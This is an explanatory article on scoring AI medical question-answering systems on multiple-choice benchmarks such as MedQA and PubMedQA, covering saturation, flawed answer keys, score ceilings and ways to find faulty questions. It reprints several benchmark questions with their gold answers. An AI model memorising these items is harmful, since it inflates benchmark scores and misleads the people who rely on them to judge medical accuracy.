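# Evaluating medical question-answering systems when multiple-choice answer keys limit the score

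## What a multiple-choice medical score is and where scores stand

Medical question-answering systems are computer programs that answer questions about health or medicine. Almost all current ones are large language models, which learn to produce text from very large collections of it. Developers, hospitals and researchers compare these systems mainly by their scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions that anyone can put to any system. The best-known medical benchmarks consist of multiple-choice exam questions. Each question has a few answer choices, called options, and the benchmark records one of them as correct. That option is the gold answer, and a benchmark's gold answers make up its answer key.

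A gold answer is the answer someone marked as correct. It usually matches what a careful doctor would say, but the scoring doesn't guarantee this. When systems got only half the questions right, these mismatches hardly mattered. The best systems now miss about one question in twenty on the best-known benchmark, so a few wrong answers in the key can determine which system scores highest.

### How a question becomes a score

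The following example comes from MedQA, a benchmark of practice questions for the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE), which doctors must pass to practise in the US. Jin, Pan and colleagues (2020) introduced it in *What Disease does this Patient Have?*

A 27-year-old man comes to urgent care because urinating has hurt for three days. He has type 1 diabetes, his mother has rheumatoid arthritis, and on a recent trip to Cancún he had unprotected sex with a woman he met at a bar. His temperature is 37.2 °C, and he has no sores and no rash. His urine contains white blood cells and tests positive for leukocyte esterase, an enzyme that those cells release, but a urine culture is negative. The question is what most likely causes his symptoms, and the options are:

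- A: *Chlamydia trachomatis*
- B: systemic lupus erythematosus
- C: *Mycobacterium tuberculosis*
- D: *Treponema pallidum* (the bacterium that causes syphilis)

The gold answer is A. White cells without growth in an ordinary culture suggest an organism that such cultures miss, and the sexual history makes chlamydia the obvious candidate. Jin and colleagues cite a textbook passage stating that at least a third of men with chlamydial infection of the urethra have no evident signs of inflammation there, though their urine generally contains white cells. Option C is possible, since tuberculosis of the urinary tract can also produce white cells with a negative routine culture, but it is far less likely in this patient. The correct answer to such a question is the best option, not necessarily the only possible one, so there is room for dispute when two options are closer than these.

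To score a system, an evaluator sends it the case and the options with an instruction to return a letter. A short program extracts the letter and compares it with the answer key. Over a test set of N questions, with aᵢ for the system's choice on question i and gᵢ for the gold answer,

accuracy = (number of questions with aᵢ = gᵢ) / N.

MedQA's test set has 1,273 questions, so each is worth about 0.08 percentage points. A score of 94.66% means that 1,205 answers matched the key and 68 did not. There is no partial credit, and the score does not distinguish dangerous choices from near misses or lucky guesses from sound diagnoses. Blind guessing among four options yields about 25%.

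The rule also needs no doctor to apply it, which largely explains its success. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond Multiple-Choice Accuracy* that a program can compare choices with the answer key at any scale and without medical expertise, whereas expert judgement of free-text answers is slow and sometimes prohibitively expensive. In Nananukul and Kejriwal's *From Small to Large* (2026), putting 3,076 multiple-choice questions to twelve models cost $60.60 in total, from $0.16 for the cheapest model to $20.03 for the most expensive.

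Such a score is objective in the narrow but useful sense that two evaluators with the same outputs and answer key will compute the same number. Evaluators can also compare it with human scores, since medical schools around the world test students with multiple-choice questions. Griot, Vanderdonckt and colleagues (2025), in *Pattern Recognition or Medical Knowledge?*, trace the use of these tests for language models to that practice. Google then combined several existing benchmarks into MultiMedQA to evaluate its medical model Med-PaLM, and MultiMedQA became the collection researchers report most often.

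### The main benchmarks

MedQA has one English and two Chinese parts, but in work on medical AI the name nearly always means the English part, which holds 12,723 questions including the test set. According to the appendix to the original paper, Jin and colleagues scraped these questions from three exam-preparation websites (Medbullets, AMBOSS and Lecturio), although some descriptions, including that of Griot and colleagues, credit them to the National Board of Medical Examiners, the body responsible for the USMLE. Jin and colleagues describe the material as a mixture of real exam and mock-test questions that anyone could read online. The gold answers are therefore the ones that came with the questions on those sites. Two doctors examined 100 questions from the development set, a portion set aside for tuning systems, but they judged whether a collection of textbooks held enough evidence to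 answer them (it did for 88%), not whether the gold answers were correct.

To stay within fair use, the MedQA team also deleted one wrong option at random from each question. Versions with four and five options are both in circulation, so a score means little unless the reader knows which version was used. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Answering and Explaining Challenging Medical Questions*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2024) found that OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 78.6% with four options and 74.2% with five.

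The human baselines for MedQA are less reliable than they look. Jin and colleagues declined to give one, because the best medical students earn almost full marks while the weakest fail. Later papers, such as *Can large language models reason about medical questions?* (Liévin, Hother and colleagues, 2022), nonetheless quote 60% as a passing score and 87% as an expert score. The second number probably comes from *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020), which estimated that a test-taker at the 95th percentile of the US licensing exam would score around 87%. If so, the "expert" score is that of a very good exam candidate answering different questions from those in MedQA.

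*MedMCQA* (Pal, Umapathi and Sankarasubbu, 2022) is an Indian dataset of 193,155 questions in 21 subjects, taken from mock tests and two entrance exams for postgraduate medical training, AIIMS PG and NEET PG. Medical professionals wrote the mock tests, as *Medmarks* (2026), a recent suite of medical benchmarks, also reports. The gold answers came with the questions from official websites, other open websites and books. The questions average about 13 words, against more than 100 for MedQA, and most test recall of a fact instead of presenting a patient.

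MedMCQA splits its questions by exam, using mock tests for training, NEET PG questions for development and AIIMS PG questions for testing. The gold answers for the test set are not public, so most evaluators report scores on the development set, often on a sample of it. The human figure of 90% is the average mark of the top candidates in the real exams, and was not measured by giving people the MedMCQA questions.

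*PubMedQA* (Jin, Dhingra and colleagues, 2019) tests how well a system reads research rather than how well it would treat patients. Its questions come from medical articles whose titles are questions, such as whether statins before coronary bypass surgery reduce atrial fibrillation afterwards. The system sees the title and the abstract without its conclusion, and must answer yes, no or maybe. The researchers who wrote the article supplied the question, but two medical students chose the gold answer, and only one of them could read the conclusion. When their labels differed, they discussed the question and dropped it if they could not agree. This produced 1,000 labelled questions, half of which form the test set.

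PubMedQA's human baseline of 78% is the score of one student, who worked without the conclusions and was graded against labels the same student had helped settle. The other student, who saw the conclusions, scored 90.4%. A program that always answers "yes" gets 55.2%, so PubMedQA has a much higher floor than a four-option exam.

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a general benchmark of 57 subjects, from law to physics. Students collected its questions from free online sources, including practice material for the licensing exam, and the gold answers again came with the questions. Medical papers usually report six of the subjects: anatomy, clinical knowledge, college biology, college medicine, medical genetics and professional medicine. Griot and colleagues count 1,089 test questions in these six. The 87% figure mentioned above is for professional medicine. Hendrycks and colleagues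 estimate expert accuracy on MMLU as a whole at 89.8%, using educated guesses where exam statistics were missing.

MedBullets is the newest and smallest of the five, and no human baseline exists for it. Chen and colleagues gathered 308 questions that the Medbullets study platform had posted on X between April 2022 and December 2023, along with the platform's answers and explanations. The questions are modeled on Steps 2 and 3 of the licensing exam, which emphasize clinical reasoning more than Step 1 does. MedQA drew on the same platform, but it contains none of the 308 questions.

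GPT-4 scored 66.2% on the four-option version, more than 12 points below its MedQA result. The easier Step 1 questions in MedQA do not explain the gap, because GPT-4 did just as well on MedQA's Step 2 and 3 questions alone. Chen and colleagues conclude that the newer questions are harder, but the same pattern would appear if GPT-4 had already seen the older ones.

### Scores from 2020 to 2026

When MedQA appeared in 2020, the best system its creators tried, a language model with extra training on biomedical papers, scored 36.7%. By 2022 the best model trained specifically for such questions had reached 50.3%. Liévin and colleagues then had Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, reason through each question 100 times and took the most frequent answer. This method scored 60.2%, just enough to pass. A year later GPT-4 scored 86.1% and Google's Med-PaLM 2 scored 86.5%.

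Nananukul and Kejriwal ran fourteen models from six providers on 23 and 24 September 2026, using the same prompt for each, and compared the results with these older ones. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The GPT-4 figure for MedBullets comes from Chen and colleagues.

| Benchmark | Codex (2022) | GPT-4 (2023) | Med-PaLM 2 (2023) | Best of fourteen (September 2026) | Quoted human expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
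| MedQA | 60.2 | 86.1 | 86.5 | 94.7 | 87 |
| MedMCQA | 59.7 | 73.7 | 72.3 | 83.8 | 90 |
| PubMedQA | 78.2 | 81.2 | 77.4 | 81.6 | 78 |
| MedBullets | – | 66.2 | – | 89.1 | – |

Qwen 3.7 Plus from Alibaba and GPT-5.6 Luna from OpenAI tied for first place on both MedQA and MedMCQA. Two DeepSeek models followed on MedQA with 94.4% and 94.0%, so nine questions out of 1,273 separate first place from fourth. Qwen 3.5 9B, which is small enough for a hospital to run on its own hardware, scored 91.9% on MedQA, higher than the 2023 version of GPT-4. PubMedQA scores have barely changed in three years. Every model scored 5.5 to 16.2 points lower on MedBullets than on MedQA.

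The fourteen models include none from Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini families, so 94.7% is the best result in this comparison rather than a record. Nananukul and Kejriwal consider the claim of expert-level performance firm on MedQA, marginal on PubMedQA and false on MedMCQA. Even the MedQA claim is weaker than it seems, because it shows only that the models scored above a strong exam candidate's mark on a different set of questions.

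Vals AI's *MedQA* (2026), a leaderboard by a company that tests language models, lists higher scores. In its last ranking, dated 16 April 2026, OpenAI's o1 is first with 96.52%, followed by GPT 5.1 with 96.38% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview with 96.37%. These scores are not comparable with the September results, because Vals AI drew 2,000 questions at random from MedQA, more than the test set contains, and added versions of them with racial stereotypes written into the case.

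Differences in testing procedure can affect scores more than differences in questions. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick has 43.3% on the Vals AI list and 89.9% in the September comparison, a gap far too wide for the choice of questions alone to explain. The more likely causes are the prompt, the way a provider served the model, or the program that extracts the answer letter. Cohere's Command R+ is last on the Vals AI list with 2.65%, far below what blind guessing would earn. Vals AI notes that this model often failed to answer in the required format. Anyone comparing scores from two sources should first check whether a model that appears in both has similar scores.

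### Saturation and the limits of a score

Vals AI no longer runs MedQA on new models because it considers the benchmark saturated, meaning that leading systems score so close together near the top that the benchmark no longer separates them. The company's notice says almost all recent models score above 95%, but only 13 of the 95 entries on its own list do, and several models from 2026 score below that. The top of the list is better evidence of saturation. The first eleven models are within 0.7 points of one another, and the leader dates from 2024, so no newer model had scored higher in more than a year. Stanford AIMS Lab's *MedHELM MedQA*, a database entry, also marks a set of 1,000 MedQA questions as saturated, based on the results of 13 models.

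A benchmark is saturated only if the leading models are both hard to tell apart and near the top of the scale. The four leading models of September 2026 are as hard to tell apart on MedMCQA as on MedQA, but they score only 82% to 84% on MedMCQA, and Nananukul and Kejriwal call only MedQA saturated. Saturation also depends on which systems are compared. MedQA still separates weak models from strong ones, since Llama 3.1 8B scored 67.5% in the same run. Yang and colleagues therefore still see a use for it as a first screen, because a model that cannot reach 60% may not merit any clinical evaluation. Many of the questions don't help rank better systems, however, because twelve of the September models all answered the same 1,448 of the 3,076 questions correctly.

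Some of the last few points below 100% may have nothing to do with gaps in the systems' medical knowledge, and some of the points they earn may not reflect medical knowledge either.

The answer key can limit a score. A question is flawed if its gold answer is wrong or outdated, if it lacks information needed to answer it, or if more than one option is defensible. Even a medically faultless system would lose marks on flawed questions, and the highest expected score for such a system is the benchmark's ceiling. The two leading systems in September each missed 68 MedQA questions. If just 3% of the gold answers were wrong, 38 questions would be affected, and a system could gain on its rivals on those questions only by giving the same wrong answers as the key.

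Sampling error can raise or lower a score. The 1,273 questions are a small selection of those an examiner could have set, and a different selection would have given a somewhat different score. The 95% confidence interval for the leaders' 94.7% runs from 93.3% to 95.8%. The same comparison used only 303 questions from MedBullets, so the interval around a score of 87.8% there is more than seven points wide. The four leading models have overlapping intervals on every benchmark.

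Familiarity, which many papers call contamination, is a system's prior exposure to the questions, usually through its training data. A system that has seen a question before can pick the right letter without working out the diagnosis. MedQA's questions were on public websites before the benchmark existed, and the benchmark has been public since 2020. Vals AI acknowledges that developers may have trained their models on it.

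The answer options can also raise a score. A system may eliminate three implausible choices without being able to name the fourth unprompted, and a doctor with a patient has no list to choose from. Because flawed questions lower a capable system's score while familiarity and the options raise it, a score of 95% alone does not show whether the system's medical accuracy is higher or lower than that.

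## Work out the highest score the answer key allows

A MedQA score combines two things: how well a system answers sound questions, and how often it happens to give the recorded answer to flawed ones. Only the first measures medical accuracy. Three quantities separate them:

- f, the share of questions that are flawed
- a, the system's accuracy on the sound questions
- g, the rate at which the system agrees with the answer key on the flawed questions

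The measured score S is the average of the two rates, weighted by the number of questions behind each:

S = (1 − f)a + fg.

Two systems that take the same test face the same f, so the difference between their scores is

ΔS = (1 − f)Δa + fΔg.

*Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine* (Saab, Tu and colleagues, 2024), which introduced Google's Med-Gemini models, provides an estimate of f for MedQA. At least three US doctors reviewed each test question, and on a strict count 7.4% of the questions (about 94 of 1,273) were flawed.

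### The ceiling for a faultless system

A medically faultless system gets every sound question right, so a = 100%. Its expected score depends on how often it would agree with the key on flawed questions. If it never does, the ceiling is 1 − f, or 92.6%. This ceiling is too low, because the system would still sometimes match the key on questions with certain kinds of flaws.

When the gold answer is wrong, such as a treatment that doctors have abandoned, a system that answers correctly loses the whole mark. When a question lacks something needed to answer it, such as an electrocardiogram that the text mentions but does not include, the system has to guess. If it can't rule out any of the four options, it will match the key a quarter of the time. When two options are equally defensible, it will match the key half the time.

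Saab and colleagues give a share for each flaw, which is enough to calculate a better ceiling:

| Flaw | Share of questions | Expected agreement with the key | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing information | 3.8% | 25% | 2.85 |
| Wrong or outdated gold answer | 2.9% | 0% | 2.90 |
| More than one defensible answer | 0.7% | 50% | 0.35 |
| All flawed questions | 7.4% | 18% | 6.10 |

On these assumptions, a faultless system would score 93.9% on average. The weakest assumption is that it has a 25% chance of answering correctly when a question lacks information, since the rest of the case usually rules out some options. The ceiling rises to just under 95% if the system can narrow the choice to two, and to just under 97% if the missing information makes no difference to the answer. MedQA's ceiling is therefore best given as a range of about 94% to 97%.

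A ceiling matters only when scores come near it. In *TamilEOT* (2026), a dataset for detecting when a speaker on a Tamil telephone call has finished, one listener's check of 197 clips implied that 97.1% of the test labels were correct. The best model scored 86.13%, so label quality did not limit its score. On MedQA, however, the leading systems already score within the estimated range for the ceiling.

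### How flawed questions distort a gain

Suppose a new version of a system improves from 97% to 99% on sound questions, while its agreement with the key on flawed questions falls from 60% to 40%. This could happen if the new version works out the right answer in cases where the old one gave the recorded one. With f = 7.4%, the scores are:

- before: 0.926 × 97% + 0.074 × 60% = 94.3%
- after: 0.926 × 99% + 0.074 × 40% = 94.6%

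The system's measured score rose by about 0.4 points, although its errors on sound questions fell by two thirds, from about 35 to about 12. It gained some 24 marks on those questions but lost 19 on flawed ones, a net gain of five.

If agreement had fallen to 30% instead, the better system would have scored 93.9%, lower than its predecessor. In general, a fall of 12.5 points in g cancels each point gained in a, because (1 − f)/f = 12.5. Conversely, a system that learns no new medicine but raises its agreement on flawed questions from 40% to 60% gains 1.5 points, twice the gap between first and eleventh place on the Vals AI list.

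Flawed questions have this effect only when g differs between the systems. If both agree with the key equally often, a true lead of 2 points shows up as 1.85, which is hardly a distortion. Randomly placed errors are almost as harmless. Suppose each wrong gold answer were equally likely to be any of the three incorrect options. A system would then match it only by making the same mistake, with probability (1 − a)/3, and the score would be

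S = (1 − f)a + f(1 − a)/3.

Each extra point of medical accuracy now adds 1 − 4f/3 points to the score, where f is the fraction of gold answers that are wrong. If f is 2.9%, each extra point adds 0.96 points, so differences between systems shrink by about 4% and their order stays the same. The order can reverse only if the errors follow a pattern that some systems reproduce more than others.

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, estimated that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average across ten widely used test sets, and about 6% in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Correcting the ImageNet errors barely changed the ranking of 34 models. On the mislabelled images alone, however, NASNet, a large model, ranked first against the original labels and 29th against the corrected ones, while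 the much smaller ResNet-18 went from last to first. One explanation they offer is that larger models had learned to reproduce systematic labelling mistakes.

They then removed correctly labelled images at random, which increased the share of images whose original label had been wrong. On corrected labels, ResNet-50 beat the smaller ResNet-18 at the starting share of 2.9%, but ResNet-18 overtook it at about 9%.

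This reversal is partly due to the comparison itself, because no model can match both the wrong label and the right one. A model that does better on one therefore tends to do worse on the other. Northcutt and colleagues also used ResNet-50 to find the suspicious labels, which probably favoured that model and similar models on the corrected set. The ranking over the whole benchmark held after correction, which is a more dependable result.

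Nananukul and Kejriwal later found a similar result on medical benchmarks. They had a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, check the gold answers of 612 questions from their four benchmarks, and then removed the 125 questions whose answers it still rejected after a second review. Every system's accuracy rose by two to three points, and the order of the twelve systems changed in only one place. DeepSeek V4 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro had tied at 86.83%, with 2,671 correct answers each. After the removal, Flash scored 89.87% and Pro 89.56%.

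These percentages imply that Pro had earned 28 marks on the removed questions and Flash 19. Because the two had tied overall, Flash led by nine questions on the rest. Nine questions out of 2,951 are too few to call Flash the better system, but they show that the term fΔg affects real scores.

### Why scores have passed the simple ceiling

The two leading systems of September 2026 each missed 68 MedQA questions, although about 94 are flawed. Even if every miss fell on a flawed question, both systems must have given the recorded answer to at least 26 of the others, or 28%. OpenAI's o1, with 96.52% on the Vals AI list, needs more:

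g ≥ (0.9652 − 0.926) / 0.074 = 53%.

This figure assumes that the 2,000 questions in the Vals AI sample are flawed as often as those in the test set, which nobody has checked. It is also a minimum, because if o1 got any sound questions wrong, it must have agreed with the key on more of the flawed ones to reach the same score. Under the same assumption, o1's accuracy on sound questions is between 96.2%, if it agreed with the key on every flawed question, and 100%, if it agreed on only the minimum.

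Lucky guessing is a poor explanation for the September leaders' score of 1,205 out of 1,273. A faultless system that guessed as in the table would get about 1,195 questions right, give or take three or four.

Actual agreement can be much higher than these minimums. When Saab and colleagues left out the flawed questions, their best model's accuracy rose only from 91.1% to 91.8%. Solving the formula for g gives about 82%, so a model well below today's leaders already agreed with the key on about four in five flawed questions.

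One possible reason is that the flaw often does not change the answer. A question may refer to a missing X-ray when the patient's history alone identifies the disease. The Med-Gemini results support this explanation for many of the questions, because leaving out those with missing information, or those with several defensible answers, did not significantly change accuracy. The model evidently did about as well on them as on sound questions. If a faultless system could do the same by medical reasoning, these questions do not belong in f, and the ceiling is close to 97%.

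However, harmless flaws cannot explain why the model agreed with wrong gold answers. If it matched the key on 92% of the other flawed questions, it must have matched about two thirds of the supposedly wrong gold answers to reach 82% overall, whereas a system that made no errors would match none of them.

The model may have learned the exam's conventions, which doesn't help patients. For example, a question about the best next step can have an answer that exam writers expect even where current practice differs. Med-Gemini could have learned these conventions because its training included 10,177 MedQA questions from the same websites as the test set.

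The model may also have memorised the key. This should be easiest to notice on questions where the key is wrong, because medical knowledge would lead the model to a different option. If it often agrees with the key on those questions, that is a reason to test whether it has seen them before, but not proof, since a learned convention would have the same effect.

The doctors may also have been mistaken. They all worked in primary care, but the questions cover many specialties. They also agreed less often about wrong gold answers than about missing information. If they wrongly rejected a gold answer, a faultless system would still choose it.

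If the flaws are harmless or the doctors were wrong, f is too high and the true ceiling is above the calculated one. If the system has learned conventions or memorised answers, the calculated ceiling may be right, and the system has gained marks that a purely medical answer would not earn.

The choice of f matters just as much. When Saab and colleagues counted a question as flawed on a majority vote instead of a unanimous one, they discarded up to 20.9% of the test set. The simple ceiling would then be 79.1%. GPT-4 had already scored higher than that in 2023, so most of those questions cannot have had flaws that stop a system from matching the key.

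The ceiling bounds the expected score of a system that answers from medical knowledge alone. A real system could exceed it, and could even reach 100% by reproducing every faulty gold answer. A score below the ceiling also does not show how accurate a system is. With f = 7.4%, a system scores 92.0% if it gets 99% of sound questions right and matches 5% of flawed keys, or if it gets 93% of sound questions right and matches 80% of flawed keys. Near the ceiling, an evaluator has to know which questions produced a gain before treating it as medical progress.

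### How much of the PubMedQA plateau the key explains

PubMedQA scores have stopped rising far below 100%. The increase from 81.2% in 2023 to 81.6% in 2026 is only two questions out of 500. Even that gain disappears if the starting point is the 82.0% that the official leaderboard lists for GPT-4 in November 2023 with Medprompt, an elaborate prompting method from Microsoft. Two other GPT-4 entries from that year scored 75.2% and 80.4%, so the model version and the prompt affected the score more than three years of progress did.

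The original estimate of label errors is far too small to explain why scores have levelled off at what looks like a ceiling. Jin and colleagues, who built PubMedQA, put the error rate of its gold answers as low as 1%. One of the two students who labelled the questions disagreed with the final labels on 9.6% of them, and the other on 22%. Multiplying these rates gives 2.1%, and Jin and colleagues took roughly half of that as the chance that both students had made the same mistake.

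If they are right, the highest score the answer key allows is about 99%. But the calculation assumes the students make mistakes independently, although an ambiguous abstract could mislead both. It is also based on scoring the students against their own labels, and it leaves out questions that a system lacks the information to answer.

PubMedQA is designed to be answered without the conclusions, which the systems do not see. The student who saw them scored 12 points higher than the student who did not, though with only two students, some of that gap may reflect ability. Still, the best systems since 2023 have scored slightly above the student who had the same information as the systems.

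The conclusion matters most when a finding is hedged, because its wording can decide whether the label is "yes" or "maybe". "Maybe" is the rarest label, at about 11%, so a system that never gives that answer can score at most 89%. One leaderboard entry, based on GPT-3.5, has an accuracy of 79.6%, above the human 78.0%. But its macro-F1, which gives the three possible answers equal weight, is 55.8% against the human 72.2%, which suggests that it handles "maybe" badly.

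The number of questions that every system gets wrong is a rough measure of how many labels are faulty. All twelve systems that Nananukul and Kejriwal analysed missed the same 42 PubMedQA questions, or 8.4% of the test set. One of them is whether the Barthel index, a score of everyday functioning, is an adequate measure of stroke outcome on its own. The gold answer is "yes", and all twelve systems answered "no".

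If all 42 gold answers were faulty, they would account for 8.4 of the 18.4 points between the best score and 100%, but probably fewer are faulty. Across the four benchmarks, Claude Opus 5.5 rejected the gold answers to 65 of the 107 questions that every system missed. At the same rate, about 26 of the 42 would be faulty, which is about 5 points. Faulty labels on these questions therefore explain roughly 5 to 8 points of the gap. There may be more faulty labels among the questions that at least one system got right, since a system can easily match a faulty label by chance when there are only three possible answers.

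Lack of medical knowledge probably does not explain most of the remaining 10 to 13 points. Llama 3.1 8B trails GPT-5.6 Luna by 27 points on MedQA, but on PubMedQA they score 77.8% and 78.0%. A majority vote of all twelve systems reaches only 82.2%, which suggests that they tend to fail on the same questions. This would happen if the abstracts often do not determine the recorded answer, or if the systems shared a habit, such as treating every statistically significant result as a plain "yes".

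An evaluator can test these explanations by showing the systems the conclusions, a variant of the test that Jin and colleagues defined in the original paper. If scores rise to around 90%, the hidden conclusions explain much of the plateau. If scores stay near 82%, the more likely causes are the labels and how systems use "maybe".

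## Find the faulty and ambiguous questions

The share of flawed questions determines the ceiling on scores, but to judge a particular gain, an evaluator has to know which questions are flawed. Finding them takes scarce expert time. Relabelling a whole benchmark takes the most, and tracing questions to their source takes much less. The other methods are automated, but they only flag suspect questions, which clinicians still have to check.

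### Relabelling by doctors

Saab and colleagues based the 7.4% estimate for MedQA on ratings from 18 doctors. At least three doctors rated each question independently, in two steps.

In the first step, the doctor saw the question and its four options but not the gold answer. The doctor chose every option that seemed right, or none, and noted whether the question referred to something absent, such as a figure or a lab result. If so, the doctor also judged whether seeing it would change the answer. In the second step, the doctor saw the gold answer and could revise the choice, since raters who never see it may reject a good answer only because they didn't think of it. The doctor didn't see it earlier because raters who already know the answer may not notice that information is missing.

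A doctor's rating counted against the gold answer if the doctor's final choice still left that answer out, and as a sign of ambiguity if the final choice still included more than one option. The total was 7.4% when the vote had to be unanimous and as much as 20.9%, or about 266 questions, when a majority was enough.

The two totals are so far apart because the doctors often disagreed. On average, two doctors' choices on the same question overlapped by about 50% before they saw the gold answer and about 75% afterwards. Some doctors probably recognised that the gold answer was better than their own, and others may have deferred to it.

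A single doctor's verdict on the gold answer matched the unanimous vote 87.6% of the time. The unanimous vote rejected an answer only when every doctor did, so in the other 12.4% of cases the single doctor rejected an answer that at least one other doctor accepted. Together with the 2.9% of gold answers that every doctor rejected, this means a single doctor rejected roughly 15%, about five times as many as the unanimous vote. An audit with one rater per question would therefore flag far more questions than other doctors would confirm.

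Even the unanimous figure can include questions that some raters did not object to. Saab and colleagues drew committees of three at random from each question's raters, and the same doctor could fill more than one seat. If two of a question's three raters objected to it, 8 of the 27 possible draws would produce a unanimous objection. The 7.4% is an average over 1,000 rounds of such draws, not a count of 94 particular questions.

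Each rating took 255 seconds on average, so three ratings per question add up to at least 270 hours of doctors' time. The audit covered every question, whether or not a system had answered it correctly. Its main weakness is that the raters were generalists and were not instructed to look anything up. Individual agreement with the unanimous vote on wrong gold answers fell to 74.6% on the questions that Med-Gemini had missed, where an evaluator most needs a reliable verdict.

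### Tracing questions to their source

The study platforms behind MedQA still maintain their questions, so an auditor can check whether a question has changed since 2020. In *Benchmark Integrity and Reasoning-Trace Errors in Medical Question Answering*, Liu, Liu and Wright (2026) compared each of the 63 test questions that OpenAI's o1 missed in January 2025 with the current version on its original platform.

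Fourteen of the 63 questions needed a figure that MedQA does not include. One asks about a patient's pressure-volume loop, a graph of the heart's pumping cycle, and refers to the graph as shown. Another describes a 43-year-old woman with heartburn, a chronic cough and hand pain that is worse in winter. On the original platform, it came with a chest scan of her scarred lungs that is essential to the diagnosis, but the text does not mention a scan. A search for words such as "shown" or "figure" would find the first question but not the second.

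Another 12 questions were ambiguous, and the platforms had since corrected them. In one of these, a 3-month-old girl coughs and struggles to breathe while feeding, and she has less energy than other babies. Her mother had no medical problems before the birth, and the baby has never turned blue. The doctor hears a high-pitched heart murmur at the lower left edge of the breastbone. The question asks which abnormality is associated with the most likely cause:

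- A: 22q11 deletion (a missing piece of chromosome 22)
- B: deletion of genes on chromosome 7
- C: lithium exposure in the womb
- D: maternal alcohol consumption

The murmur suggests a hole between the lower chambers of the heart. Both A and D can be associated with this defect, and MedQA's version gives no clear reason to choose one over the other. The corrected version adds one sentence: "Tetany is noted when taking the blood pressure." Tetany is an involuntary muscle spasm, often caused by low calcium. A 22q11 deletion can impair the glands that regulate calcium, so the new sentence makes A the best answer.

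In total, 26 of o1's 63 apparent errors (41%) were on flawed questions. The check needed only 63 lookups and produced specific evidence that anyone can verify. But it works only when a benchmark has a maintained source. Liu and colleagues did not try it for MedMCQA or PubMedQA, which have none.

The method also relies on the platforms to correct their own mistakes. Liu and colleagues treated the other 37 questions as real errors by o1, but some may have wrong gold answers that no platform has corrected. Probably few do, because three other models (o3-mini, GPT-4.5 and DeepSeek-R1) matched the key on 38% to 49% of them. A larger gap is that nobody looked up the 1,210 questions on which o1 matched the key.

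### Agreement among models against the key

An evaluator who has already run several systems can find suspicious questions in the existing results by looking for those where the systems gave the same answer and it differs from the key. In the September 2026 comparison by Nananukul and Kejriwal, 107 of the 3,076 questions were missed by all twelve models in the main analysis. On 94 of these, at least eight models gave the same answer.

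Given how the 107 questions divide among the benchmarks, random guessing would produce such agreement on about 20 of them, compared with the 94 observed. If twelve models each picked one of three wrong options at random, eight or more would pick the same one about 6% of the time. On PubMedQA, which has only two wrong answers per question, this would happen 39% of the time.

Nananukul and Kejriwal found three recurring patterns:

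- **Corrupted options.** Some MedMCQA questions have typing errors that make the options hard to interpret. In a question about a child's molar, one option contains the words "All buccal cusp are fo same size". Ten of the twelve models chose A, and the gold answer is B.
- **A more natural reading.** The most obvious reading of some questions leads to the models' answer instead of the gold answer. In one MedBullets case, a man who drank heavily and vomited overnight has bright red blood in his stool. All twelve models chose the same cause, and the key records another.
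- **"Yes" or "maybe".** Some PubMedQA questions depend on how to label a qualified finding. One asks whether an ultrasound count of egg follicles predicts the outcome of IVF better than age and a hormone level do. The gold answer is "maybe", and all twelve models answered "yes".

However, models can share a mistake. They learn from overlapping collections of web text, so a common misconception can mislead all of them. Exam writers also design wrong options to attract people who make a particular error, and an option that attracts the models too would produce the same pattern as a wrong gold answer. Nananukul and Kejriwal had no clinicians review the 107 questions, which they describe as warranting review rather than as confirmed errors.

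The method also misses many flawed questions. Only 12 of the 107 are from MedQA, whereas the doctors' unanimous votes imply that about 37 MedQA questions have wrong or outdated gold answers. Even if all 12 had wrong gold answers, the method would have found only about a third of the 37. A question drops off the list if even one model matches its wrong gold answer, through luck, memory or a learned exam convention, so adding models shortens the list. An evaluator can avoid this by flagging every question on which most of the strong models choose the same non-gold option, whatever the weaker ones choose.

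### Statistical screening of response patterns

Strong systems should answer a sound question correctly more often than weak ones. If the weak ones do better, the question may be flawed. Exam designers have long checked their questions this way, and Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to AI in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*.

They start from the usual practice of summarising a system by its average score. If that score captures everything the answers reveal about a system's ability, the answers must follow the Rasch model, a standard model in test theory:

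P(system i answers question j correctly) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − zⱼ)),

where θᵢ is the system's ability and zⱼ is the question's difficulty. Greater ability then raises the chance of success on every question. As a result, success on one question should never correlate negatively with success on another, and success on any question should correlate positively with the total score. A question that breaks this pattern is a suspect.

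Suppose six systems have overall scores of 95%, 94%, 92%, 85%, 77% and 67%. If only the top three match the answer key on a question, the correlation between matching the key and overall score is 0.85. If only the bottom three match it, the correlation is −0.85. A wrong answer in the key would produce this negative correlation if the better systems knew the right answer.

Truong and colleagues use this correlation and two measures of how each question relates to the others. They first tested the measures on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems in which human reviewers had marked 88 of 997 questions as invalid. The measures found invalid questions faster than simpler methods, such as picking the questions on which models disagree most. But the share of invalid questions fell quickly further down the list, and no single measure found them all.

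In the best result across nine benchmarks, one of them on medical reasoning, experts confirmed that 84% of the flagged questions were flawed. Once the answers have been collected, the computation takes about a minute for 1,000 questions.

Screening by correlation cannot assess many of the questions on easy benchmarks. If every system answers a question correctly, or every system misses it, the scores don't vary and so can't correlate with anything. In the September comparison, this applies to 1,555 of the 3,076 questions, including all 107 that every model missed. Searching for shared misses finds questions that correlation can't, so an evaluator should do both.

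With only twelve systems, a correlation has to be below about −0.58 to be unlikely to arise by chance, and in a benchmark of a thousand questions a few will fall that low by chance anyway. A sound question can also have a negative correlation, for example when a small model with medical training answers questions in a specialty better than larger general models do. If the strongest systems have learned to reproduce a wrong gold answer, the correlation is positive and doesn't reveal the error.

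Another test that takes few resources is to replace the wrong options with city names, which should make the gold answer obvious, and flag the questions that models still get wrong. Song and Park (2026) tried this in *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* on samples of 1,000 questions from each of four general benchmarks, which left 30 suspect questions in total. The test itself had caused the failure in 21 of them, for example because a city was a valid answer to a question about what does not belong in a group. Only the other nine were possibly flawed.

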